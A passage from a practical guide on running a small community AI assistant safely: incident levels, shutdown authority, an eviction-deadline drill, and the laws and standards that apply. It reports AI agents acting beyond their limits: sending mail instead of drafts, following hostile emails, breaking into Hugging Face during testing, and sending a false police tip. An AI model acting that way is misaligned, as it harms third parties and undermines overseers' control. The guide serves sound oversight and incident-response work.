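This takes about 12 hours a month, just over a third of the stewards' time. With the looser filter it would take more than half. If one steward is away, the other should halve the random sample before skipping the test, because the test covers the whole system and the sample covers only members who agreed. The Inference Cooperative's compute group must also send members monthly updates, although its published tasks don't mention monitoring. The association's letter should include the number of conversations that a person read, so that members can see how much privacy they are giving up.

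Volunteers can go through this routine without really checking anything. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, call an arrangement "fictional human oversight" when the reviewer lacks the practical ability to judge independently. Their article is an argument and contains no new data, but two of the measures it suggests, review time and the share of planted errors found, are easy for a small group to record. The chair can look for these signs that monitoring has lapsed:

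- The guard has flagged nothing for a week. With about ten flags a week as normal, it has almost certainly stopped running.
- Members have reported nothing for a month. If three reports are normal, this should happen by chance only about one month in 20, so somebody should test the button.
- A steward has marked 35 conversations as read in 20 minutes, when careful reading takes an hour and three-quarters.
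- Reviewers have missed every planted mistake for two months.
- The last test has no date or marks, or the server still holds text that it should have deleted.

If the chair finds one of these, the stewards should have a week to fix it. If they can't, the association should limit the system to drafting and routine translation, as it would if the adviser were away, until somebody is checking the answers again.

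## Responding to an incident

Monitoring protects members only if somebody acts on what it finds. In the hypothetical tenants' association, this person will usually be a volunteer with a day job, who may learn of a problem by phone in the evening and have nobody to consult. The group should decide in advance what counts as an incident, who may switch the system off and who may switch it on again.

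### Incidents and near misses

An incident is an event in which the system caused harm or broke its rules. A near miss is one in which it nearly did, and often only luck or one attentive person prevented an incident.

| Kind | Incident | Near miss |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice | A tenant misses a hearing because the assistant gave her the wrong date | She checks the date against the court's letter in time |
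| Leaked conversations | A stranger reads members' questions about arrears | A steward finds an unprotected backup that nobody seems to have opened |
| Hijacked server | Someone uses the model to write spam | Someone guesses a steward's password but fails the second log-in check |
| Agent acting outside its job | The agent emails the landlord when it should only have written a draft | The mail program blocks the message |
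| Abuse by a member | A member gets the assistant to write threats and sends them to a neighbour | The guard model stops the request |

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the main official definitions of an AI incident, which differ on whether near misses count. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, includes alleged near harm, while the EU's AI Act and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, count only harm that has happened. The association should record both actual harm and near misses, because a near miss can reveal a fault before it harms anyone.

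Sidhu and colleagues also say it is unsettled whether a recurring failure counts as one incident or many. A small group can count each cause as one incident. If a leaflet misleads 12 tenants, that is a single incident affecting 12 people, and it stays open until the stewards have replaced the leaflet and tried to reach all 12.

By this definition, incidents won't be rare. The association's safety case allows for about two mistaken actions a month, and each one that harms somebody is an incident. Most incidents will be minor, so the response should depend on how serious the incident is.

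### Who may switch the system off

| Level | What has happened | Who may stop it without asking | Who may restart it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Minor | Someone can put it right within a day, and nobody's rights, money, safety or privacy are at risk | Either steward, for the affected use | The same steward, after fixing it |
| 2. Serious | Someone could lose money, a right or her privacy, but there is still time to prevent it | Either steward, the adviser or a committee member, for the affected use or agent | A steward and the adviser together |
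| 3. Severe | Someone has suffered a loss that is hard to undo, someone may be in danger, or a stranger has got in | Any of these people, for the whole service, and any member in the office may pull out the network cable | The chair, the adviser and one steward, in writing |

At higher incident levels, more people are allowed to stop the system and more must agree before it restarts. A needless stop inconveniences members for a day or two, but a premature restart can mislead another tenant. If two people disagree about the level, they should act on the higher one and resolve the disagreement later.

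The person stopping the system also has to decide how much of it to stop. Japan's AI safety institute (Japan AISI) warns that an organisation that can't tell how far an incident reaches may suspend far more than necessary. Suppose a committee member closes the association's whole service, and it stays closed until a steward's next session, 38 hours later on average. Members would have asked about 158 questions in that time. If finding help elsewhere takes ten minutes a question, they would spend about 26 hours in total looking for it.

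The association earlier estimated that a member loses 40 hours to an urgent mistake. Closing everything is therefore worthwhile only if it has at least a 66 per cent chance of preventing one such mistake. Closing only the answers about eviction, court dates and appeals affects about 11 questions, with less than two hours lost, so a chance of about 4 per cent is enough.

Saul (2026), who runs Amazon's incident-response team for cloud customers, recommends preparing one decision tree that covers what a team can isolate without stopping everything else, and what doing nothing would cost. The association's could fit on a card beside the server:

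- If a stranger may be in the machine, pull out the network cable but leave the power on, because switching it off erases the computer's memory and any evidence there.
- If an agent is doing something it shouldn't, cancel its keys with the mail provider and any other outside service, then stop it.
- If the assistant gives wrong answers about rights, money or health, turn off those answers and leave drafting on.
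- If one member is misusing the system, block her account.

The agent's keys come first because the agent may also be able to act through other computers. Participants at a May 2026 workshop held by NIST, the US standards institute, warned that isolating one machine may not contain an agent with access to several connected services, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

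### The first hour, day and week

In the first hour, the steward stops the affected part, notes the time and who reported the problem, and copies the evidence before anyone starts repairs. The copy should include records of recent answers, the logs, the settings, the leaflets and the exact model file with its checksum. The association's model is 4.7 gigabytes, so it fits on a cheap memory stick.

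She also has to pause automatic deletion. Otherwise, after seven days, the server will erase conversations the guard flagged, perhaps before anyone has read them. The pause should cover only material relevant to the incident, because members were promised that their data would be stored only briefly.

Restarting the server can also destroy evidence. If the answers look strange, the steward should ask the ten fixed questions she uses to check the hardware before she restarts it. A restart would clear a flipped bit, and she might then be unable to tell what caused the problem.

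If an intruder may have stolen passwords or keys, the person handling the incident should replace them from a different computer, since the intruder could record new ones typed on the server. She should replace the stewards' passwords, members' log-in tokens, the agent's keys and the key to any hosted model.

Ordinary logs may not reveal tampering with a model, because its answers may shift only slightly, according to The Legal 500's *When The Model Becomes The Crime Scene* (2026). The article adds that an AI supplier's contract may not require it to help investigate. A group with its own copy of the model can check the weights without the supplier's help. If the file's checksum still matches the one from installation, nobody has changed the weights on the disk. The steward should also compare the leaflets and the system prompt with an old backup, since an intruder could have altered them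 weeks earlier.

The stewards should return to the last tested version by the end of the first day. They should restore the model, the inference server, the system prompt and the leaflets together, because the acceptance test covered that combination. If an intruder used a flaw in the old software, the stewards need a corrected version instead. If the intruder had control of the machine, the stewards should erase it and rebuild from a backup that predates the break-in, since the intruder may have left a way back in.

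The people affected should hear on the same day, even if nobody knows the cause yet. They need to know what was wrong, what the right answer is, what to do now and who to call. After a leak, each member should also be told which of their own conversations a stranger may have read. The chair should check that day whether the law sets a deadline for reporting the incident to an authority.

When a member abuses the system, the software may not need repair. If someone is in danger, the steward should call the emergency services before touching the server. The committee should then hear the member's side, because the guard may have flagged a letter quoting threats that the member received. If the steward lives next door to the member, somebody else should read the conversation.

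The rest of the week is for finding the cause. This can be harder than with ordinary software, because a model may answer the same question differently each time. A steward who asks once and gets the right answer has learned little. If the fault appears one time in ten, asking 20 times gives her an 88 per cent chance (1 − 0.9^20) of seeing it at least once. If she asks the model why it made the mistake, it will give a plausible explanation that may have nothing to do with the real cause.

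Once the stewards have a fix, they should repeat the question that failed, add it to the acceptance test in several wordings, and run the test again. The 60-question sample is enough if they only changed a leaflet. If they changed the model, they need all 420 questions, so part of the service may stay closed for more than a week unless other members help with the marking.

If the signatories decide to restart, they should record what changed, what the test showed and which risk remains. They can also decide against restarting. If few members used the agent, for example, shutting it down permanently may be easier than making it safe.

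### A drill: the wrong eviction deadline

In-Q-Tel (2026), a non-profit that invests in technology for American intelligence agencies, offers a 60-minute role-play in which participants make decisions about a fictional AI system. The association can run a similar exercise in one evening, with the chair holding the script. All the details here are invented, including the law.

Thirty-five days ago, a volunteer uploaded a leaflet that gives tenants 28 days to answer an eviction claim, when the law allows 14. The adviser is supposed to check answers about eviction, but the software identifies these questions by a few keywords, and it missed 12 from tenants who wrote about "papers from the court". At 6 pm on a Tuesday, the adviser rings one of the two stewards, as the other is on holiday. A tenant is in the office with a printed answer, and her real deadline passed last week.

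When a member misses a deadline because of a legal answer from the AI, it is a level-three incident. The safety case already requires the association to withdraw legal answers in that situation, so the steward can do so without asking anyone.

| Time | What should have happened by then |
|---|---|
| 6.10 pm | The steward has turned off everything except drafting and routine translation, and put the adviser's number on the chat page. |
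| 6.25 pm | She has paused deletion and copied the records, leaflets, settings and logs. |
| 6.40 pm | The code on the printed answer has led her to the leaflet. She has removed it and counted the other answers that used it. |
| 7 pm | The adviser has confirmed the right deadline, and the chair has messaged all 400 members. |
| 9 pm | The adviser has tried to phone everyone the steward can identify. |
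| Wednesday, 9 pm | Volunteers have phoned the members who didn't reply. |
| Saturday | The steward has corrected the leaflet and the rule that selects answers for checking. |
| The next Tuesday | The signatories have the new test results and decide whether to restart. |

In a drill, the group can act out the first hour of an incident in real time and talk through the rest, sending messages only to the participants. It should actually turn off the AI's legal answers, since the steward may not remember where the setting is. The chair may also discover that the only list of members' phone numbers is on the server.

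The message goes out at 7 pm because tenants are running out of time. Suppose the 12 questions came at a steady rate over the 35 days, and each tenant asked on the day her papers arrived. Then about five tenants are still within their 14 days, another five have missed the deadline but think they have time left, and the other two have probably answered late. If nobody warns the five who still have time, one will miss the deadline about every three days.

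The message might read: "If you have had court papers in the last five weeks, you may have only 14 days to answer, not 28. Ring the adviser now, even if the date has passed." It gives the right deadline, so it helps even a tenant who never replies. Every member gets it, so it doesn't reveal who used the assistant. It is addressed to tenants who have had court papers rather than those who used the assistant, because some may not remember what they asked or may not want to say.

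The steward has little information to help her find the 12. The records show that 30 answers used the leaflet, but they contain no names or text. The conversations that some members agreed to store for 30 days identify six people. After 250 members reply to the message, ten volunteers phone the other 150, which takes each volunteer 45 minutes at three minutes a call. The replies and calls identify ten people, five of whom the steward had already found, so she now knows of 11.

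She doesn't know that the total is 12, but she can estimate it from the overlap between the two searches. Biologists use the same method to count fish. If the searches are independent, the total is about

(found by the first search × found by the second search) ÷ found by both = 6 × 10 ÷ 5 = 12.

So one tenant has probably still not been found. There may be more, because a tenant who refuses to let the association store her conversations may also be less likely to answer its calls. If the association had stored no conversations, it would have to rely on the messages and calls, the adviser's diary, the noticeboard and knocking on doors. In some places it could also check the court's published list of hearings.

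The drill should lead to two repairs, because either a correct leaflet or a working check would have protected the tenants. A second person should compare every deadline in a new leaflet with its source. The stewards should also add "papers from the court" and similar phrases to the rule that holds answers for the adviser, then rerun the 60 urgent test questions.

### Learning from near misses

According to the chair's script, the adviser had noticed the 28-day figure in the first week, in two answers that the software did hold. She corrected both and released them to the tenants, but told nobody about the error. If she had reported it and the stewards had removed the leaflet after seven days, only two or three of the 12 wrong answers would have reached members.

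Kasneci and Kasneci argue that many failures become a normal part of people's work before anyone recognises them as hazards. A careful adviser can contribute to this if she corrects the system's mistakes without telling anyone, because the system then looks better than it is.

She also sees far more near misses than incidents. If 2 per cent of the 200 urgent answers she checks each month are wrong and she catches nine in ten of those, she corrects about 43 a year and misses about five. The association would spot a pattern sooner in the corrections, where a leaflet that appears four times stands out, than in the five mistakes, which its members may never report.

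Sidhu and colleagues note that mature high-risk industries collect near misses systematically, but that AI has no widely adopted equivalent. The association can keep its own list of near misses, recording the date, the answer code, what was wrong and who noticed. The stewards can check it monthly for repeated causes. People will stop adding to the list if it gets them into trouble, so the chair should thank volunteers who admit their own mistakes, such as uploading the wrong leaflet.

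### The ten practices from NIST, the NSA and CISA

On 16 October 2026, three American agencies, NIST, the NSA and CISA, published a more formal procedure, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices for incidents with AI agents. The NSA is the country's electronic intelligence agency, and CISA works to protect civilian networks and infrastructure. "Super intelligence" in the title means artificial intelligence, because a recent executive order directs agencies to use the new term, as ExecutiveGov explains.

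Even so, the agencies wrote their practices mainly for laboratories. The practices address organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, though the agencies add that they may also apply to those who deploy such agents. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, CISA singled out cutting-edge systems that are not yet public and have reduced safeguards. A small chat model in a tenants' office is very different from these systems.

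The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits on its task or people's ability to oversee it. If the association's agent is limited to drafting letters but finds a way to send one on its own, that could qualify. If it sends the letter because of hostile instructions in an email, the agencies treat the action as instructed, so prompt injection doesn't count as the main cause of a control incident. Giving someone the wrong eviction deadline isn't a control incident either, because the model only answered a question.

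The table sorts the practices by how well they suit two volunteers. The details of practices 3 to 10 are based on a summary by lawyers in the National Law Review.

| Stage | Practice | Fit | What the association would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls | Can follow | Give an agent only the access it needs, list the addresses it may contact, and have a quick way to stop it |
| Prepare | 2. People's readiness | Needs adapting | Use the severity scale and the drill, and ask a steward from another group to act as the outside auditor |
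| Detect | 3. Monitoring | Needs adapting | Record tool calls and set fixed limits, since nobody can watch in real time |
| Detect | 4. Testing and protecting the monitors | Mostly presupposes a laboratory | Store logs where the agent can't change them, but skip simulated attacks on the monitors |
| Respond | 5. Evidence | Needs adapting | Save the model file, settings and relevant records, but not every conversation |
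| Respond | 6. Shutdown | Can follow | Stop the agent, cancel its keys and rebuild what it damaged |
| Recover | 7. Checks before restarting | Can follow | Restore the tested version, replay the incident and confirm that the limits work |
| Report | 8. Affected parties | Can follow | Tell everyone harmed, including outsiders such as a landlord who received a false letter |
| Report | 9. Government | Mostly presupposes a laboratory | Make any report the law requires, and leave voluntary reports to NIST and the NSA to those who test advanced agents |
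| Report | 10. The public | Needs adapting | Tell members and similar groups, without details that identify a neighbour |

Most practices combine several measures, so even those marked "can follow" contain parts that volunteers should skip. For example, practice 1 recommends infrastructure dedicated to a single use, and practice 7 includes advice on recovering from an incident without training the model to repeat it. But the agencies also advise expecting agents to find and exploit mistakes in the set-up, and a steward can often follow that advice for free by withholding permissions.

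Of these practices, preserving evidence fits the association worst. A laboratory can preserve everything its test agents did, because the conversations are its own. The association's records are about tenants, and if it kept them all in case of an incident, a break-in would expose far more about them. A National Law Review article describes a similar conflict for companies and suggests resolving it before an incident happens.

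The practices give outsiders harmed by agents little advice about what to do themselves. In a TechRadar opinion article, *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga objects that the practices are written for laboratories and leave these outsiders out. This is only partly fair, since under practice 8 a laboratory should notify them, and practice 2 includes a way for them to report problems.

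The article also criticises the exclusion of prompt injection, which matters more to a small group. An agent that reads the association's mail is probably more likely to follow a hostile email than to escape its limits unprompted. Two volunteers need one procedure for both cases, even if the agencies can reply that ordinary cybersecurity guidance covers attacks. At 6 pm the volunteers won't know whether someone tricked the agent, and they have to stop it either way.

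NIST may produce guidance closer to what the association needs. Its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announces plans to update its general guidance on incident response. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, the agency is considering a separate part on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions, because a technically secure system can still cause harm through incorrect answers. The eviction drill is a good example of this problem.

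### How long organisations with staff take

Organisations with professional staff can also be slow to find out what their systems have done. Agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, between 11 and 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. According to OpenAI's August 2026 *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company traced the break-in to its own agents on 20 July, nine days after it began.

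Public disclosure often takes longer. Manifold Security, which sells security for AI agents, keeps a ledger of publicly reported incidents in which agents took harmful actions that their operators didn't intend. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that the ledger contained 59 incidents by 30 October 2026, all from July 2025 to September 2026. The median time from an agent's first action to disclosure was 70 days. Only 24 per cent of the disclosures fully explained the root cause, and 12 per cent gave the exact model and version.

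Manifold benefits if these incidents look frequent and badly handled, which is a reason for caution about its figures. The ledger also leaves out incidents that companies haven't disclosed, and the median will probably rise if those become public. The individual cases in TechRadar's article involved delays of similar length. Anthropic said that a false tip one of its models sent to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days, and OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach there.

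These periods don't all measure the same thing. A company may warn the people affected weeks before it publishes anything, and the wait for that warning matters most to a tenant. But if the association had taken 70 days to warn anyone in the drill, all 12 tenants would have missed their deadline.

Once it knows about a problem, the association could respond much faster than these companies, because it can text all 400 of its users in an evening. It can also easily identify the exact model version, which it records with every answer. But it has difficulty noticing problems. In the drill, it took 35 days to learn of the problem, when a tenant brought in a printed answer.

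### Where to report

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), from an industry body for large AI developers, distinguishes reporting from sharing. Reporting means giving formal notice to an authority, while sharing means exchanging what is learned with other organisations. A small group may need to do both, and whom it should contact depends on what went wrong.

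| Where | What to send | What happens to it |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Harm or near harm from which others could learn | Editors may add it to the public collection, but they don't repair anything |
| The maintainers of Ollama, Open WebUI or other software | A fault, with the version number and the steps that produce it | They may correct it in a later version and publish a warning |
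| The model's developer, or whoever compressed the file | A harmful fault in the model | They may correct or remove the download, but can't recall copies |
| The data-protection authority | A leak of personal information | It may ask questions, give advice, order changes or close the case |

The steward should report a security flaw privately to the maintainers, through the project's contact for security reports, because a public post would tell attackers about it before a fix exists. Anything sent to the AI Incident Database may become public, so the steward should leave out names, addresses and any detail, such as the burst pipe, that would identify a tenant to her neighbours. Before relying on another channel, such as the proposed Shared AI Findings Exchange, the steward should check that it is running and accepts reports from small groups.

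None of these channels is likely to help the 12 tenants. The maintainers look after software and the authority deals with personal data, so neither covers a wrong deadline in a local leaflet. The database could record the error for others to learn from, but other groups may not find the entry. It hosts several systems for classifying incidents, but Sidhu and colleagues report that nobody has applied any of them to the whole collection.

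Sidhu and colleagues also note that little research has examined how to support people who report incidents voluntarily, including those who lack the technical knowledge to describe what failed. Such reports matter even where professionals run the monitoring. They cite a study of AI cloud services in which people, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of incidents.

Harm spread over many separate installations is even harder to detect. If the same compressed model misreads dates on 50 community servers, each group may notice one odd answer and blame its own leaflets. No provider sees all 50, and one of the open problems Sidhu and colleagues list is how to count such a case. The association can make the pattern slightly more likely to be noticed by sending other groups that use the model a half-page note with the model file's checksum, the question that failed and the correct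 answer. Another steward could then test her own copy in five minutes.

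## Which laws and standards reach a small deployer

In the eviction drill, the hypothetical tenants' association warned its members because its own plan required it. A law might also have required the warning, or the testing beforehand, depending on where the group is, what it uses the system for and whose data it holds.

### The AI Act, step by step

The EU's AI Act assigns duties by role and by use. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended it, and the changes took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cobalt. With the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a group can work out its position in six steps:

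1. Check for a link to the EU. The Act covers bodies located there, and bodies elsewhere if people in the EU use what their system produces. A British charity that answers questions from members in Ireland therefore has to continue.
2. Rule out private use. A person who uses AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes has no duties. This protects the tenant who asks about her own boiler, but not the association, even if all its stewards are unpaid.
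3. Check the open-source exemption, which rarely helps a chat service.
4. Ask whether the group uses the system under its own authority. If so, it is a deployer.
5. Ask whether the group also developed the system, or had it developed, and put it into service under its own name. If so, it is a provider as well, even if it charges nothing and only its own members use the system.
6. Compare each use with the Act's lists of banned and high-risk uses. Most of the heavy duties depend on this step.

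The open-source exemption covers AI systems released under free and open-source licences, unless the system is put to a banned or high-risk use or falls under the transparency rules in Article 50. A chat assistant falls under those rules because it interacts directly with people, but the exemption might still cover a program that sorts incoming mail into folders. Open-weight models don't always have open-source licences. Meta's Llama licence, for example, requires the largest companies to ask for permission.

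Step five is the least certain. The association downloaded a model, added a chat page, leaflets and a system prompt, and might call the result "Tenants' Helper". It has arguably developed an AI system, with the model as one component. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that one organisation can be both a provider and a deployer. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European security standard, similarly treats an operator that changes a system as a possible provider. A group that installs a finished assistant without changing it is more clearly only a deployer. The association should assume it has both roles.

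Retraining doesn't usually make a group responsible for the model itself. Guidelines that the European Commission issued in 2025 treat someone who modifies a general-purpose model as its new provider only if the change uses more than a third of the original training computation. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens needed

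6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion = 7.2 × 10^23 operations.

If the association's card performs 100 trillion operations a second, it would need about 76 years to reach a third of that.

### What the association owes under the Act

The association's present uses aren't high-risk. The high-risk list includes systems that help a judicial authority interpret the law, but not systems that explain the law to a tenant. It also includes systems that assess eligibility for benefits on behalf of a public authority. Explaining a benefit rule to a member isn't high-risk, but the association's use of its assistant would be if the council paid it to screen applicants that way.

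So the Act sets no accuracy requirement for advice about an eviction deadline, the association's most dangerous ordinary use. It also wouldn't require a report of the wrong deadline in the drill. The Act's deadlines for reporting serious incidents, which Sidhu and colleagues list as 2, 10 or 15 days depending on the harm, apply only to high-risk systems.

Four lighter duties remain:

- As a provider, the association must make sure that members know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. A sentence above the chat box is enough if everyone can read it, including members who use a screen reader.
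- As a provider, it must also mark generated text so that a computer can detect it, as far as this is technically feasible. Basic editing that barely changes a member's own text is exempt. This is the hardest of the four for volunteers, because text easily loses its marking when someone copies it.
- As a deployer, it must label AI-written text that it publishes to inform the public on matters of public interest. A newsletter article about rent law needs no label if a person has reviewed it and the association takes editorial responsibility.
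- In either role, it must support its volunteers' understanding of AI. Since the Omnibus, it doesn't have to guarantee any particular level, so an evening's training with the drill would be a reasonable start.

The transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) explain their scope. In an accompanying communication, the Commission (2026) postponed formal adoption of the guidelines until every translation was ready, but that doesn't delay the duties.

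The maximum fine for breaking the transparency rules is 15 million euros or, for a business, 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized enterprises, it is whichever is lower. If the association had an income of 20,000 euros and counted as an enterprise, its maximum would be 600 euros. But the EU defines an enterprise by its economic activity, and a purely voluntary association might not have any. On a literal reading, it would then lose the protection meant for small bodies, and its maximum would be 15 million euros. An authority is unlikely to impose such a fine, because the Act requires penalties to be proportionate.

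### The same test for a clinic and a school

The table assumes that each body has installed a general chat model and built its own assistant around it, as the association did.

| Body and use | High-risk? | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic translates appointment letters | No | Transparency duties now |
| Clinic ranks emergency patients by urgency | Yes | High-risk duties from 2 December 2027 |
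| Clinic uses the model as a medical device | If the device needs an outside assessment | High-risk duties from 2 August 2028, and medical-device law already |
| School explains homework | No | Transparency duties now |
| School marks pupils' work or decides admissions | Yes | High-risk duties from 2 December 2027 |
| School infers pupils' emotions from their faces or voices | Banned, except for medical or safety reasons | It must not start |

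A clinic that buys a finished triage system is its deployer. If the clinic instead tells a general chat model to rank emergency patients, it changes the model's intended purpose and becomes the provider of a high-risk system. It then needs risk management, a quality system and technical documents that it must keep for ten years. The original developer normally has to help, unless it has clearly ruled out high-risk uses. Small enterprises may use a simplified form for the documents. Even so, two volunteers couldn't realistically do this work, so a small clinic should use a product built for triage.

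As a deployer, the clinic would have to assign trained people to oversee the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months, unless data-protection law requires otherwise. For logs that contain conversations, the clinic couldn't safely copy the association's rule of deleting members' text after 30 days. A clinic that provides public services would also have to assess the system's effects on patients' fundamental rights before first use and send the results to the authority.

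A school has more flexibility than the table suggests, because there is an exception for tools that improve finished human work. An assistant may qualify if a teacher has already marked an essay and it only improves the wording of her comments. A system that profiles pupils never qualifies. To rely on the exception, the school, as provider, would have to write down why it applies and register the system.

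The high-risk duties apply to systems already in service before the deadline only if their design later changes significantly. Switching to a new model might well count as such a change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, which would affect many state schools.

### Data protection applies in every role

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, still applies alongside the AI Act. An association that decides why and how to process members' personal data is a "controller" under the GDPR, whatever its size. The exemption for household activity covers a member at home but not the association.

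The association needs a lawful reason for each kind of data it stores, and it has to tell members what it keeps, why and for how long. It must keep no more data than it needs, protect what it keeps, and usually answer within a month if someone asks to see their data. It needs a further lawful reason to store health information, which a tenant might include in a letter about damp and asthma.

A tenant can agree to let the association store her conversation for 30 days, but she can't consent for the landlord or neighbour she names in it. The association may be able to rely on its legitimate interest in finding mistakes, if this doesn't override the neighbour's interests. That is another reason to store answer codes and document dates instead of text where possible.

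If the association rents a model as a backup, it needs a contract that limits what the provider may do with the data. If the processing is likely to create a high risk for people, the association must also assess that risk before starting. A clinic that puts many patients' records through a model will probably need to do this. For the association, one more page in the safety case might be enough.

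A personal-data breach includes loss and alteration as well as theft. The association must report one to the data-protection authority without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. It must also tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. If a steward discovers on Friday at 8 pm that a stranger has read questions about arrears, the deadline is Monday at 8 pm. She can send what she knows and add details later.

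In November 2025 the Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring reports only for high-risk breaches. A group should plan for 72 hours unless it has confirmed that a change is in force. Losing the only copy of members' case notes to a failed disk would probably count as a breach, but the wrong eviction deadline in the drill wouldn't, because nobody lost, altered or disclosed personal data.

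Every U.S. state has a breach-notification law, but the deadlines and the kinds of data covered differ. A clinic subject to the federal health-privacy law generally has to notify patients within 60 days.

### Where US state laws stop

The best-known state laws on AI safety regulate companies that build the most powerful models. Illinois's SB 315 requires audits only of developers with more than $500 million in revenue. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, addresses frontier developers. California's SB 53 also concerns frontier developers, whose models took more than 10^26 operations to train, a computation that would take the association's card almost 32,000 years.

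These laws also define incidents on a different scale. Sidhu and colleagues explain that New York dropped an earlier threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage, and adopted California's definition of a "critical safety incident", which covers events such as loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury. California requires a report within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition does not cover a tenant losing her flat after a wrong answer, even one from a frontier developer's model.

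So these laws may make the model somewhat safer before the association downloads it, but they don't cover how the association runs it. Other state laws can apply to organizations of any size. Illinois, for instance, has banned AI therapy since 2025, and a community clinic there couldn't avoid the ban by running the model itself.

### Older law still covers the answers

Consumer-protection law concerns what a group promises. In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer", of never testing whether its service worked as well as a human lawyer. The company agreed to pay $193,000. Many non-profits are outside the FTC's reach, but a group that operates for its members' financial benefit may not be, and state laws vary. The association should not claim that "an adviser checks every answer" when the adviser checks only the urgent ones.

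Under negligence law, the association is liable if it owed the member a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and caused her loss. *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 Canadian small-claims decision, is the closest well-known case. The airline's chatbot misinformed a passenger about a refund for travel after a death in the family. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal disagreed and ordered the airline to pay about 800 Canadian dollars. The correct rule was elsewhere on the airline's website, but the tribunal didn't expect the passenger to check one page against another. A source link under the association's answers may therefore reduce mistakes, but the association could still be liable for them.

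That case involved a paying customer and a large company. A court might treat free help from volunteers differently, but free advice can still lead to liability. In *Chaudhry v Prabhakar* (1988), the English Court of Appeal held a man liable to a friend for careless advice about a used car. The precedent is weak because he had conceded that he owed her a duty of care. In the United States, a federal law shields volunteers from many claims of ordinary carelessness, but not the organisation itself. If a group isn't incorporated, its officers may be personally liable.

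A written safety case could help or hurt the association in court. It is evidence of care because it shows that the stewards tested the system and arranged checks, but it also shows that they expected two mistaken actions a month and went ahead. The association would still be in a better position than a group that had never measured its errors, particularly if the association had acted on its results. The chair should ask the association's insurer, in writing, whether the policy covers advice from an AI system.

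The EU's new product-liability rules treat software as a product and apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. They cover injury, property damage and lost data, but not purely financial losses such as a missed benefit payment. They also exclude free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Because of these limits, they would rarely help one of the association's tenants.

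Rules on professional advice may limit the system before anything goes wrong. In many US states, only lawyers may apply the law to a particular person's situation, although anyone may publish general information. In 2022, the non-profit Upsolve sued in New York to protect its plan to train non-lawyers to give free advice on debt lawsuits. In Germany, tenants' associations may advise their members, but someone with a legal qualification has to give or guide the advice. England lets anyone give general advice on housing law but regulates immigration advice, even from charities that give it free. The association's decision to exclude immigration questions therefore makes legal as well as practical sense. Before the association allows any legal answers, it should ask a local lawyer whether the adviser's checks are enough.

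### What the main standards expect

No law requires the association to adopt a technical standard. Following one could still give it a tested list of tasks and, in a dispute, some evidence that it took reasonable care. The table lists the four most likely candidates. The Center for Internet Security (CIS) divides its security controls into three tiers, starting with the basic one.

| Standard | Intended user | Staff and documents assumed | Cost | What two volunteers could meet |
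|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001, on managing AI | Any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI | Managers who set policy and review it, an impartial internal auditor, risk and impact assessments, and a record of which controls apply | Roughly 200 Swiss francs for the text, with certification extra | A one-page policy, named roles and a yearly review, but not certification |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Organisations of any size that design, deploy or use AI | People from several disciplines who work through 72 outcomes under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage | Free | A selection of outcomes, since the framework is voluntary and has no pass mark |
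| ETSI EN 304 223, on AI security | Developers, operators and those who control the data | Security professionals, staff training, an inventory, threat analysis, logs, and incident and recovery plans | Free | The inventory, the plans, restricted permissions and notices to members, but only a simple threat analysis |
| CIS Controls, basic tier | Small organisations with little security expertise | Someone who looks after the computers, and short written procedures for 56 safeguards | Free for a group's own use | Most of it, with an exception for automatic updates |

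ETSI's standard fits the association's technology best. It defines a system operator as any organisation that deploys an AI model within its own infrastructure, and covers open-source models. EVS, the Estonian standards body, offers it free in its catalogue as *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). But according to its disclaimer, the standard is meant only for suitably experienced professionals. About 30 of its mandatory provisions refer to system operators, and the association would often count as a developer too, because it adapted the system.

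The association could meet some of ETSI's provisions in an evening. It would have to tell members before it changes the model, publish a way to report security flaws, and explain how it stores members' data. It would also have to re-evaluate a released model before using it, which its acceptance test already does. The standard recommends independent security testers, who would be harder to find. The standard's requirement to log user actions needs care, but the association could log sign-ins and changes to settings without storing conversations.

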